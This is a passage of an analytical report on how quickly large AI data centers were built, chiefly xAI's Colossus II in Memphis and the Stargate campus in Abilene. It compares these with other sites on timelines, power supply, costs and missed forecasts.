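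The 91 days fit much better if the count started with the first racks. July 20 is 91 days before October 19, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a post by Musk that showed some racks installed in July. The implied pace of installation is also plausible. At 72 GPUs per rack, 110,000 GPUs fill about 1,530 racks, so crews would have installed 17 racks a day for the first cluster and 24 a day for the second. The original Colossus averaged 26 racks a day from the first rack to 100,000 chips.

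If this reading is right, the 91 days should be compared with the 61 days xAI took to go from first hardware to 100,000 chips at the original site. By that comparison, xAI took longer at this step the second time, but it also installed far more computing capacity, because each new rack contained nearly three times as much.

It is less clear when the 64 days began. Epoch AI dates the second cluster to April 6, 2026, which would put the start of SpaceX's count around February 1. If crews had instead started right after the first cluster, they would have finished on December 22. But on January 13, a large array of fans that Epoch AI links to the second cluster still looked slightly incomplete. A February start is therefore more likely, with the cooling nearly ready and mostly racks left to install. A December finish is still possible, because estimates of cooling capacity from satellite images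 are rough.

The end point of the 64 days is also uncertain. SpaceX calculates its computing capacity by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each one draws, and it warns investors that the result does not represent actual consumption. If "brought online" also refers to installed chips, the 64 days could have ended when the last rack was in place, before the site could run every chip at full load, but no public record confirms or rules this out.

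If the 64-day count started in February, it leaves out about 105 days after the first cluster, when crews were installing more cooling, batteries and turbines. SpaceX cites the 64 days as evidence of how quickly it can scale a facility "once built".

### Power from across the state line

Colossus II had a worse energy supply than the first site, which had a large gas main in the road outside. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, Colossus II still had no utility power in May 2026 and only a small domestic gas line. The turbines at the first site had also caused a public dispute in Memphis, and the Greater Memphis Chamber had said in May 2025 that there would be no turbines in the city for Colossus II.

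xAI put them in Mississippi instead. In mid-2025 it bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, just across the state line, and ran medium-voltage cables from there to the data center. Mississippi's regulators allowed it to operate temporary turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported. The state treats the machines as mobile because they sit on trailers.

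xAI rented much of the equipment. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company, owned a fleet of about 600 megawatts in September 2025, of which roughly 400 served xAI. Solaris was also renting capacity from other companies to deliver sooner. xAI could build quickly partly because suppliers already had hundreds of megawatts of turbines to lease.

According to Cleanview, the Southaven plant grew from 18 temporary turbines in the summer of 2025 to 27 late that year, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview's analysts had counted 59 in satellite images and estimated their capacity at 1.3 gigawatts. Mississippi had issued a permit in March for 41 other, permanent turbines, but xAI had not yet installed any of them.

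In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running turbines without the permits it says federal law requires. The NAACP believed there were 33 turbines on the site. The state regulator then confirmed 46, so even opponents watching the plant closely had missed more than a quarter. When the NAACP asked in May for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

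The federal government sided with xAI, but in October a judge threw out the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, according to a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Earthjustice, 2026, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*). The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

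On October 30, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. This undercuts the reasoning behind the 12-month exemption, though she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The first cluster had been running for about a year when she ruled.

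Musk posted on November 29, 2026 that SpaceX was connecting Colossus II to the Tennessee Valley Authority's 500-kilovolt network, which would add almost a gigawatt (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). His post came 21 months after the land clearing.

### The dispute over one gigawatt

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus II was operational and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI disagreed two days later. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch's analysts could see only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter.

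Even at about 700 megawatts, the top of Epoch AI's error range, the cooling would have fallen far short. The power supply was also too small, since the turbines in Southaven had reached only about half a gigawatt by the end of 2025.

SpaceX's later disclosures also cast doubt on the January date. The company put Colossus and Colossus II together at about 1.0 gigawatt as of March 31, ten weeks after the post. Colossus accounts for roughly a third of that, so Colossus II had perhaps 0.7 gigawatts of chips installed, though they may not all have been able to run. Musk may have been counting chips delivered or on order, or both sites together.

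The date when Colossus II passed one gigawatt depends on whether the figure covers the whole facility or only IT power. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that total facility power would reach one gigawatt in February 2026, and in January it moved the date to May. Its later entries list 490 megawatts of IT power on April 6 and 946 on June 15. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other loads, these correspond to about 690 and 1,320 megawatts for the whole facility. The site therefore passed one gigawatt of facility power between those dates, about three to five months after Musk's post. It passed one gigawatt of IT power only after the middle of June.

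On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus II at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus II to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e, making it the largest known site on both measures. Estimates of 1.1 million H100e, with New Carlisle as the only site above a gigawatt of IT power, were made before this update.

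SpaceX's own totals are now close to the outside estimates. It reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity for the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for the two Memphis sites add up to about 1.3 gigawatts in June and 1.6 in late November. Epoch AI uses the company's disclosures as one of its inputs, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. A gigawatt of capacity doesn't necessarily mean a gigawatt training run, because SpaceX shares Colossus II with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

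### Practice, money and scale

The first cluster at Colossus II took 102 days longer than the first stage at Colossus, but it was also much bigger, so IT power added per day is a fairer comparison. On Epoch AI's dates, xAI added 1.06 megawatts a day in the first stage at Colossus, 0.83 while doubling that site, and 1.03 for the first cluster at Colossus II. xAI therefore built at almost the same pace at its second new site as at its first. Computing capacity per megawatt also rose by about 60%, but that gain came from Nvidia's newer chips.

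Construction sped up later, when the site was already operating. The second cluster added 1.5 megawatts a day, and the next phase added 6.5. The 6.5 figure overstates the pace because crews had built part of that phase's cooling before its 70 days began. From October 2025 to June 2026, the pace averaged 3 megawatts a day, nearly three times that of the original build.

Practice may explain some of this, but xAI also had much more money and equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noted in September 2025 that xAI still had to raise the capital for the site's chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus II at $9.1 billion for the first cluster and $35.8 billion by June 2026. A builder that can spend four times as much will probably build faster, even without learning from practice.

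SpaceX's newest buildings may offer a better test. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) give a construction time of about five months for MiniHard, a building at Colossus II, and forecast about four months for another just south of the state line. MiniHard is probably the building whose roof was half finished in June, so these would be new structures rather than conversions. If both figures hold up, they would be the best evidence so far that the company is getting faster at construction itself. But four months is only a forecast, and neither figure comes with a start date or a date when the chips began running.

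The company is also spending money to build faster. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the site, partly to house construction workers. EconoTimes, citing an internal email, reported that in early October the company offered its employees a 20% premium for six-week assignments at two computing sites.

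## Stargate in Abilene: a campus built on open land

xAI could move its first chips into an existing factory. In Abilene, Texas, the builders started on open scrubland. They needed about 16 months to fill one building with working AI chips, and 29 or 30 months to finish all eight.

The campus is the first site of Stargate, a data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank launched in January 2025 with a pledge of up to $500 billion. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Lancium*. Crusoe, a startup that used to mine Bitcoin with waste gas from oil wells, leases the land and puts up the buildings. Oracle rents the buildings and fills them with Nvidia chips for OpenAI to use.

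### A grid connection left over from a cryptocurrency project

The site had no usable building in 2024, but it had a substation. Lancium had planned to mine cryptocurrency there, and the city annexed more than 800 acres for the project in 2021. Data Center Dynamics reported that the site could offer 200 megawatts and potentially reach one gigawatt. Lancium's chief executive said in 2025 that the company had come to West Texas for its transmission system, which dates from 2014 and carries renewable power, according to S&P Global.

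*Abilene Data Center Development*, a project description by the contractor Mortenson, gives May 2022 as the start of work on the 200-megawatt substation, two years before Crusoe cleared any land. In the second half of 2024, Mortenson moved in a main transformer from a nearby substation and created a third bay for it. Epoch AI considers the expanded substation sufficient for the first two buildings, which need about 288 megawatts at full load. If so, the third bay would have had to add almost 90 megawatts.

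The old substation probably saved little construction time. Mortenson later got the first transformer of a much larger substation running in about nine months, and crews could have done similar work while the first building went up. The old substation's grid connection was likely the bigger advantage. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven.

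xAI might have been the tenant. Oracle was discussing the site with Elon Musk before OpenAI's Sam Altman came in, according to an unnamed source of Ghaffary, Ford and Chang (2025), in *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article. The Information, a technology news site, gave a similar account based on three people who worked on the deal. It is quoted by Siegler, in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*. By that account, Musk had talked to Oracle and Crusoe about designing the site for xAI, then decided to build his own data center, and in June 2024 Oracle began developing Abilene for OpenAI instead.

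The first reports of training at the two sites came exactly a year apart, on July 22, 2024 for Memphis and July 22, 2025 for Abilene. Building on open land does not account for the whole year, because Abilene uses a newer generation of chips, which began arriving only in June 2025.

### From cleared land to eight buildings

Crusoe announced the project on July 18, 2024, seven weeks after land clearing began. The announcement, reported in insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024), already described the 200 megawatts as the first phase of a 1.2-gigawatt development.

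The date of first training comes from an OpenAI statement quoted in RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. OpenAI wrote that Oracle had begun delivering racks "last month" and that early training and inference (running a finished model for its users) had "recently" begun. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* dates the announcement to July 22, 2025. Training could have started several weeks before that, but not before the first racks arrived in June.

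| Date | Event | IT power in operation | Basis | Days since land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | None | Observation by Epoch AI | 0 |
| June 2025 | First racks | Not stated | OpenAI, quoted by RCR Wireless | 366 to 395 |
| July 22, 2025 | First reported training | Not stated | OpenAI, quoted by RCR Wireless | 417 |
| About September 26, 2025 | Building 1 in full operation | 103 MW | Estimate by Epoch AI | 483 |
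| About December 24, 2025 | Building 2 in full operation | 206 MW | Estimate by Epoch AI | 572 |
| About May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in full operation | 412 MW | Estimate by Epoch AI, probably too early | 722 |
| By September 10, 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 delivered | 618 MW | Oracle's statement, used by Epoch AI | 832 |
| About November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in full operation | 824 MW | Estimate by Epoch AI, perhaps too early | 884 |

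The build took about 14 months from land clearing to first training, 16 months to one full building and 29 months to the whole campus. These are the most useful figures for a builder with a site, a design and a grid connection.

Other start dates give different build times. The design team first met in March 2024, 18 months before Building 1 was completed. According to *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026), Rosendin, the electrical contractor, started in late July 2024. That was 14 months before Building 1 was full. Cleanview counts from September 2024, when the walls started to go up, which gives 12 months.

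Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* advertises that AI workloads went live less than a year after construction began. But when the first racks arrived in June 2025, a full year had already passed since the land clearing. Oracle may be counting from a later groundbreaking, such as Rosendin's start in July, but it gives no dates.

The "1.2 gigawatts" in the announcements is total facility power. The eight buildings together have 824 megawatts of IT power, so the campus won't reach a gigawatt of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other loads, six buildings draw about 865 megawatts and eight draw about 1,150. Abilene therefore passed one gigawatt of facility power only when the last buildings came online.

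Oracle's progress reports provide a check on the later dates. Oracle reported in June 2026 that it had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity. That is about 346 megawatts, or between three and four buildings, whereas Epoch AI counts four as running from May 23. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote in June that neither Building 3 nor Building 4 was online. Oracle had most likely handed over Building 3 and part of Building 4 by then, and finished Building 4 during the summer.

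The November date is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on a comparison: Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI expected Building 3 to take seven months from that point, so it assumed the same for Building 8. It has since moved Building 3 to late May, eight months after September, and the same reasoning would put Building 8 in late November. On November 20, Oracle described construction as close to completion, according to EconoTimes, which fits the later date better. The whole campus would then have taken about 30 months.

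### One building or two

Crusoe (2025) announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase of the campus was "now up and running". This phase has two buildings with room for about 100,000 chips, but other evidence from that month shows only one building in full operation.

A week earlier, Oracle (2025) had listed one building as running and seven as under construction. Reporters toured the site the same day, and Fortune (2025) described a half-completed complex with tens of thousands of GPUs, about what one building holds. In Epoch AI's image from September 26, cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. A filing with the state gave December 24 as the expected completion date for Building 2's data halls. By January 15, Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1.

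Crusoe's sentence may be true in the sense that part of the first phase was running. But reading it as a completion date gives 487 days for 100,000 chips, when the better estimate is 572. Cleanview seems to have read it this way, since it credits Crusoe with finishing both buildings within 12 months of starting vertical construction, the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured. By Epoch AI's dates, the second building took at least 15 months.

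Crusoe also reports that it energized both buildings within a year of the start of construction. Energizing a building means connecting it to a live power supply, which has to happen before anyone can test the equipment inside. After that, Building 1 took at least three more months to reach full operation, and Building 2 took about six.

Buildings in full operation weren't always reliable either. In early 2026, winter weather affected some of the liquid cooling equipment and buildings went offline for days, according to the Bloomberg report that Insurance Journal (2026) republished.

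### Building in parallel

Each building contains four data halls around a central utility hall. ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, a construction magazine article based on interviews with the builders, reports that a hall takes about ten months from the start of work to energizing. At that pace, building the campus's 32 halls one after another would have taken almost 27 years.

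The overlap began at the design stage, when about 25 people from the design and construction firms met at Crusoe's office in March 2024 to plan the building and the schedule together. The engineers had two weeks to produce structural designs good enough to order steel from, and less than six weeks to complete the models. Fabricated steel reached the site within the first three months.

A workshop prefabricated 672 metal wall panels per building in only four types. Crews put up 15 to 20 a day and enclosed each building in less than eight weeks, so the interior trades could start early. The halls are nearly identical, and crews moved through them in a pattern the builders call hopscotch, in which the crew that finished the first hall went to the third and the crew from the second went to the fourth.

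A subsidiary of Rosendin also built 60% of the electrical infrastructure off site, according to Bernstein, and Crusoe had equipment waiting in Abilene before the crews needed it. The city issued permits quickly. One equipment change could still have caused a 154-day delay. Rosendin's superintendent told ENR that 84 office employees from several companies helped rearrange the work, and the delay shrank to 28 days.

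About six months into the project, Crusoe asked the builders to expand from two buildings to eight. They started on the other six in March 2025, three months before the first racks arrived. For about nine of the 29 or 30 months the whole campus took, therefore, work had not started on six of the eight buildings. The second phase took about 20 months from March 2025.

Epoch AI's image from September 26, 2025 shows several parts of the campus being built at the same time. Building 1 looked complete, Building 2 was still a construction site, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a roof. Five gas turbines stood next to Building 2, with five more under construction, and the large substation was unfinished.

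**Workforce.** Abilene has 129,000 residents and too few construction workers for a project this size, so Crusoe flew in workers from all over the country. Crews worked day and night. The builders counted 2,785 crew members on site in late July 2025 and expected a peak of nearly 5,000, but by September Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers a day. Rosendin alone had about 1,800 electricians and other craft workers there at its peak, and assigned 180 supervisors.

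By May 2025, workers had spent about 2.75 million hours on the first two buildings, neither of which was finished. That equals nearly 1,400 people working full time for a year, at 2,000 hours each.

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, expected the company's costs in Abilene to reach about $12 billion without the chips, according to Ghaffary and colleagues. He later told Stanford students that Crusoe's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview puts the usual cost without chips at $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. The power plants, which most data centers don't have, explain part of the difference, but an OpenAI engineer also told The Information that Crusoe's approach of failing and iterating had "definitely not been cheap".

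### What held up each stage

Until June 2025, construction of the first building most likely limited the schedule, since the old substation could already supply power. When Ghaffary and colleagues visited in March, electricians were still wiring some of the rooms, and tubes for the cooling liquid hung loose from the ceiling. At ten months per hall, work that began in September 2024 would finish around July 2025, close to when the first racks went in. Oracle might not have been able to get the new chips much earlier, so finishing the building sooner would not necessarily have meant earlier training.

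Over the next three to four months, Oracle filled Building 1 with about 50,000 chips. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 700 racks, or six to eight a day, compared with an average of 26 a day at xAI's first Memphis site. Interior work in the building wasn't due to finish until September, so the installers may have had to wait for halls to be finished. A limited supply of chips would also explain the slower pace.

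The interior was probably the last part of Building 2 to be ready. Converge Digest reports that Abilene had received more than 96,000 chips by the time of Oracle's results for the quarter ending in November 2025. That was almost enough for both buildings, about a month before Epoch AI counts Building 2 as fully operational.

**Gas plant.** The builders added a gas plant of about 350 megawatts because the old substation could not supply enough power for the larger project. Crusoe received a permit for the plant six days after applying, according to Cleanview, and ordered ten turbines in December 2024. It chose turbines derived from jet engines because the larger ones that utilities use had waits of up to seven years.

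Ghaffary and colleagues write that the plant was meant to get the site running sooner, while Oracle describes its eventual role as backup. Both can be right if some turbines supplied power before the new substation was ready. But only half the turbines were in place in September 2025, so the plant can't have been essential for most of Building 1's load.

**The large substation.** Buildings 3 to 8 needed far more power than the old substation could supply. Mortenson started a one-gigawatt substation in spring 2025 and energized its first transformer on December 19. Permanent transformers were hard to get, so Mortenson installed temporary ones in three of the five positions. The whole substation was live by March 10, 2026, and Mortenson planned to finish replacing the temporary units by October. Waiting for the permanent units could have delayed full power by about seven months.

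A shortage of electricity may have held up Buildings 3 and 4 during the winter, since Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment by mid-January. But a shortage can't explain why neither building seems to have been running in late April, six weeks after the substation went live. The remaining work must have been inside, where satellite images can't show whether crews were testing equipment, repairing it or waiting for chips.

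Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, telling investors that the company delivered 131,000 GPUs in Abilene in the quarter ending in August 2026. That was 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which therefore had about 69,000. Together with the 96,000 from 2025, this makes 296,000, almost exactly six buildings' worth, so Oracle can have added very few chips between December and February. The new substation was still incomplete in those months and the winter outages occurred around the same time, but the figures don't show which mattered more, or whether Oracle had no chips to install.

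The summer deliveries averaged about 20 racks a day, close to the pace in Memphis. This suggests that rack installation was not the bottleneck at Abilene once the halls were ready.

Cooling and interior work limited how fast Buildings 5 to 8 could be finished. The substation had been live since March, but Building 6 still lacked chillers on March 24. At the end of July, all four buildings had roofs, but crews were still fitting them out.

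The builders kept the same team and expected to improve with each building, but the later buildings did not go up faster. Buildings 5 to 8 took 18 to 20 months from the start of the second phase, compared with 16 and 19 months from land clearing for the first two. Crusoe expanded the campus faster by putting up more buildings at once. The campus added 206 megawatts of IT power in its first 19 months and another 618 in the next 10 or 11.

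### The missed mid-2026 target

When the second phase began in March 2025, Crusoe expected to complete all eight buildings in mid-2026, according to Data Center Dynamics. Oracle repeated the target that September. On March 10, 2026, the company said the site "remains on schedule", in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable.

Oracle was responding to reports about a different plan, which was to expand the campus to about 2 gigawatts. It had been negotiating the expansion with OpenAI and Crusoe since mid-2025, but the talks had collapsed over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Power for the expansion was also about a year away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Microsoft later took over the extra site, with two more buildings and a separate power plant. The plan for the original eight buildings did not change, so the canceled expansion does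 not explain why they were late.

Two weeks after Oracle's statement, a building had no chillers, which was hard to reconcile with completion by summer. On March 27, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the remaining six buildings were due at the end of the year.

By June, Oracle had delivered 42% of the campus. It expected to add another 35% within three months, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*. By September 10 it had delivered 75%, close to the 77% it had forecast. Oracle's three-month forecast was much more accurate than Crusoe's earlier fifteen-month forecast.

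How late the project was depends on what "complete" means. All the buildings had roofs by July 28, so the structures were at most about a month late. Measured by working chips, the campus was four to five months late, on a plan of about 25 months from land clearing. Bernstein gives a much later date for the first two phases, December 2027, but he gives the same month for the third phase, so this is probably a mix-up.

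Despite the delay, OpenAI trained a leading model at the site. On September 10, with two buildings still unfinished, Magouyrk told investors that OpenAI had trained its recently released GPT-6 Astra there.

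## How other large AI data centers compare

xAI's first Memphis cluster was exceptionally quick. It reached 100,000 H100e in 131 days, a little over four months. Among eight other large sites with dated construction records, the fastest needed 500 days to reach that size and the median was about 28 months. Abilene, where the first building alone holds more than 100,000 H100e, took 483 days, so it was fast for a greenfield build.

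The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's directory, which covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. All eight builds began with land clearing.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | IT power at first operation | Days from clearing to 100,000 H100e | IT power, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 398 MW | 500 | 1,037 MW |
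| VNET, Ulanqab, China | Mar 25, 2024 | July 1, 2025 | 38 MW | 616 | 221 MW |
| Amazon, Madison site, Mississippi | Oct 2, 2023 | June 23, 2025 | 284 MW | 630 | 284 MW |
| Amazon, Ridgeland, Mississippi | Feb 24, 2024 | May 15, 2026 | 228 MW | 811 | 228 MW |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Apr 9, 2023 | Oct 14, 2025 | 321 MW | 919 | 636 MW |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | July 14, 2023 | Apr 16, 2026 | 369 MW | 1,007 | 369 MW |
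| Meta, Prometheus, Ohio | Apr 14, 2022 | Oct 14, 2025 | 76 MW | 1,375 | 676 MW |
| Huawei, Horinger, China | Oct 8, 2023 | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | Not yet reached | 170 MW |

Many of the first-operation dates are inferred from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts the first seven buildings as running in June 2025 because their roofs had been finished for more than five months. The first confirmation came in October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. The build took 616 days if it is counted to that statement instead. Ridgeland may have opened earlier than the table shows, since Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* has no dated observation between October 2025 and May 2026.

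The figure for Prometheus is the least useful. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the site began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta turned it toward AI only in early 2025, so Meta did not set out in 2022 to build an AI cluster there.

Amazon gives a much shorter build time for New Carlisle than Epoch AI does. Construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). But crews had already been clearing land for seven months by that September. Amazon's account also has the buildings running by about April 2025, two months before Epoch AI's date and six months before the public confirmation.

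In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years, and calls the 122 days at Colossus astonishing. It estimates one to three years for sites above a gigawatt, and about one extra year for each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity. Most of the eight builds were slower than the estimate of one to two years, even though that estimate counts from the planning stage. The small sites were not faster. A 42-megawatt data center in Norway, used by the cloud company CoreWeave, took at least 551 days, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, while Amazon opened more than nine times as much capacity at New Carlisle in 500 days.

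### The forecast for one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracked would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total facility power. None of the sites had reached one gigawatt yet, so this range was a forecast. Epoch AI expected five of them to do so between January and July 2026.

The table compares the forecast with the state of the sites in early December 2026. The facility figures are IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's two default factors, 1.2 and 1.4.

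| Site | Forecast for one gigawatt | Outcome | Years since construction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed around March 2026 | 2.1 |
| Colossus II | February 2026 | Passed between April and June 2026 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached, about 760 to 890 MW | 3.7 so far |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached, about 810 to 950 MW | 4.6 so far |
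| Abilene | July 2026 | Passed in November 2026 | 2.4 to 2.5 |

All five sites missed their forecast month. The low end of the range was nearly right, since Colossus II took just over a year. The high end was too low, because Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus have been under construction for more than 3.6 years.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* no longer projects any growth for Microsoft at that site, so the site may never reach a gigawatt. Prometheus should reach a gigawatt in the first half of 2027 or shortly after, about five years after the land clearing. These results depend on rough power estimates. Either site could already be above a gigawatt if Epoch AI's figure for IT power is too low by a third. New Carlisle might not have passed a gigawatt until October if its outside-air cooling adds less than 10% to the IT power.

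Forecasts for buildings that were nearly finished were more accurate. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and Microsoft announced that it was operational on April 16. Forecasts for buildings at an early stage could change a lot. In June 2026, Epoch AI still expected Amazon's Madison site to reach about 510,000 H100e that September. A month later, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* moved the date to March 2028, because images from June showed only faint outlines of three of the buildings.

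### What separates fast sites from slow ones

The two fastest builds, both xAI's, started with existing buildings, but reusing a building doesn't guarantee speed. At Zhangbei in northern China, Alibaba upgraded existing data center buildings with new chillers. The first three, with 85 megawatts of IT power, took about 14 months, from July 2024 to September 2025.

xAI itself was slower elsewhere. It has a cluster of about 12,400 chips in a rented part of an Atlanta data center. A county development authority approved the investment in January 2024, and the cluster was probably running around February 2025. Neither date is precise, and the approval is an earlier starting point than construction, but 13 months is a long time for an eighth of the chips in Memphis.

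**Power.** At Meta's Prometheus, the buildings were ready before the electricity. In 2025 Meta began putting up large weatherproof tents there instead of ordinary halls. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (measuredai) describes the tents as a way to build in months rather than the traditional four years.

The tents went up quickly. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records land clearing for the northern tents in June 2025 and a finished roof on one of them by mid-October, four and a half months later. But each group of six tents needs its own gas power plant. In August 2026 all twelve northern tents looked complete, but drone video showed no turbines running at the nearby plant. Epoch AI estimated that the first six tents would start operating at the end of November, nearly 18 months after the land clearing. The other six must wait for a plant due in the third quarter of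 2028.

Construction of six more tents, in a southern row, began between April and August 2025, according to building permits cited in Baxtel's *Meta*. By May 2026 the tents looked structurally complete. At the end of August 2026, infrared video showed heat from the roof vents of four of them, and about 69% of the power plant's turbine capacity was running. The tents therefore took at least a year from the start of construction to operation, which is much faster than most of the builds in the first table but much longer than a few months.

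Power can delay an ordinary small building too. At a Microsoft site in San Antonio, Texas, crews finished the first building before the substation. Epoch AI counts the building as operational only from July 2024, more than two years after land clearing.

Having power early doesn't guarantee a fast build either. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana was due to have grid equipment for 1.8 gigawatts in service on December 1, 2026, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* puts the first phase in January 2028, three years after land clearing began. That date is based on a Meta blog post and assumes that three gas turbines must also be finished. Two buildings already had roofs in April 2026, so some chips could start running earlier.

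**Repeated designs.** Amazon seems to use one building design at New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland, since Epoch AI's estimates come to about 57 megawatts per building at all three. Yet the first group of buildings took 500 days at one site and 811 at another, so using the same design evidently doesn't guarantee the same build time.

The advantage of Amazon's method is that crews can put up many copies of a building at once. Amazon opened seven buildings at New Carlisle together and nine more over the next nine months. During those nine months it added 1.9 megawatts of IT power a day, compared with 1.06 during xAI's first build in Memphis. Amazon's method is competitive with xAI's for someone who needs several hundred megawatts, but much slower for someone who needs only the first 100,000 chips.

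Microsoft's two Fairwater sites follow a related design with much larger buildings, and both took more than two and a half years. In Atlanta, Epoch AI counted a pair of buildings only once both were ready, although the first looked ready sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the first building in Wisconsin looked complete in January 2026, almost three months before it was fully operational. Larger buildings may delay the first usable capacity, but two sites are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

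### Delays and the other Stargate sites

Abilene is one of seven Stargate sites in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), none of the other six had any computing capacity in operation in April 2026.

| Site | Construction began | Planned facility power | State in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 2.0 GW | Roofing under way on the first building |
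| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | 2.2 GW | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | 1.4 GW | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | 1.3 GW | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land |

Epoch AI projected that the five larger sites would be complete in the last quarter of 2028, roughly three years after they started. The first buildings should come much sooner. The first one in Milam County was due for delivery in October 2026, according to regulatory filings. The developer in Shackelford County promised to hand its first building to the tenant by the end of the year, after which the tenant must get the computers running.

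The New Mexico site is in the most trouble. In July, ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's estimate that problems supplying gas to the site's fuel cells could delay it by one or two years. Two months later, Oracle cited force majeure, a contract term for events outside a company's control, and asked to defer lease and loan payments, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). Oracle says the planned opening date hasn't changed.

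The plans for Lordstown have shrunk. In September 2025, Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites* described the site as already under construction and due to come online in 2026. Seven months later, Epoch AI could see no large data center being built there, and the town had banned future data centers.

The extra land beside the Abilene campus, which Microsoft took over after OpenAI withdrew, also has a slower schedule than the original buildings. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates land clearing to November 2025 and, based on a filing, expects the first building in September 2027. That is over 22 months, compared with 16 for the same developer's first building next door. The new building is about three times as large by IT power, and the filing's schedule may allow more time than the builders need.

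At least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized that October in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). The causes included trouble getting power, permits and money. For example, Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't finance its data center in West Virginia or misses the delivery deadline.

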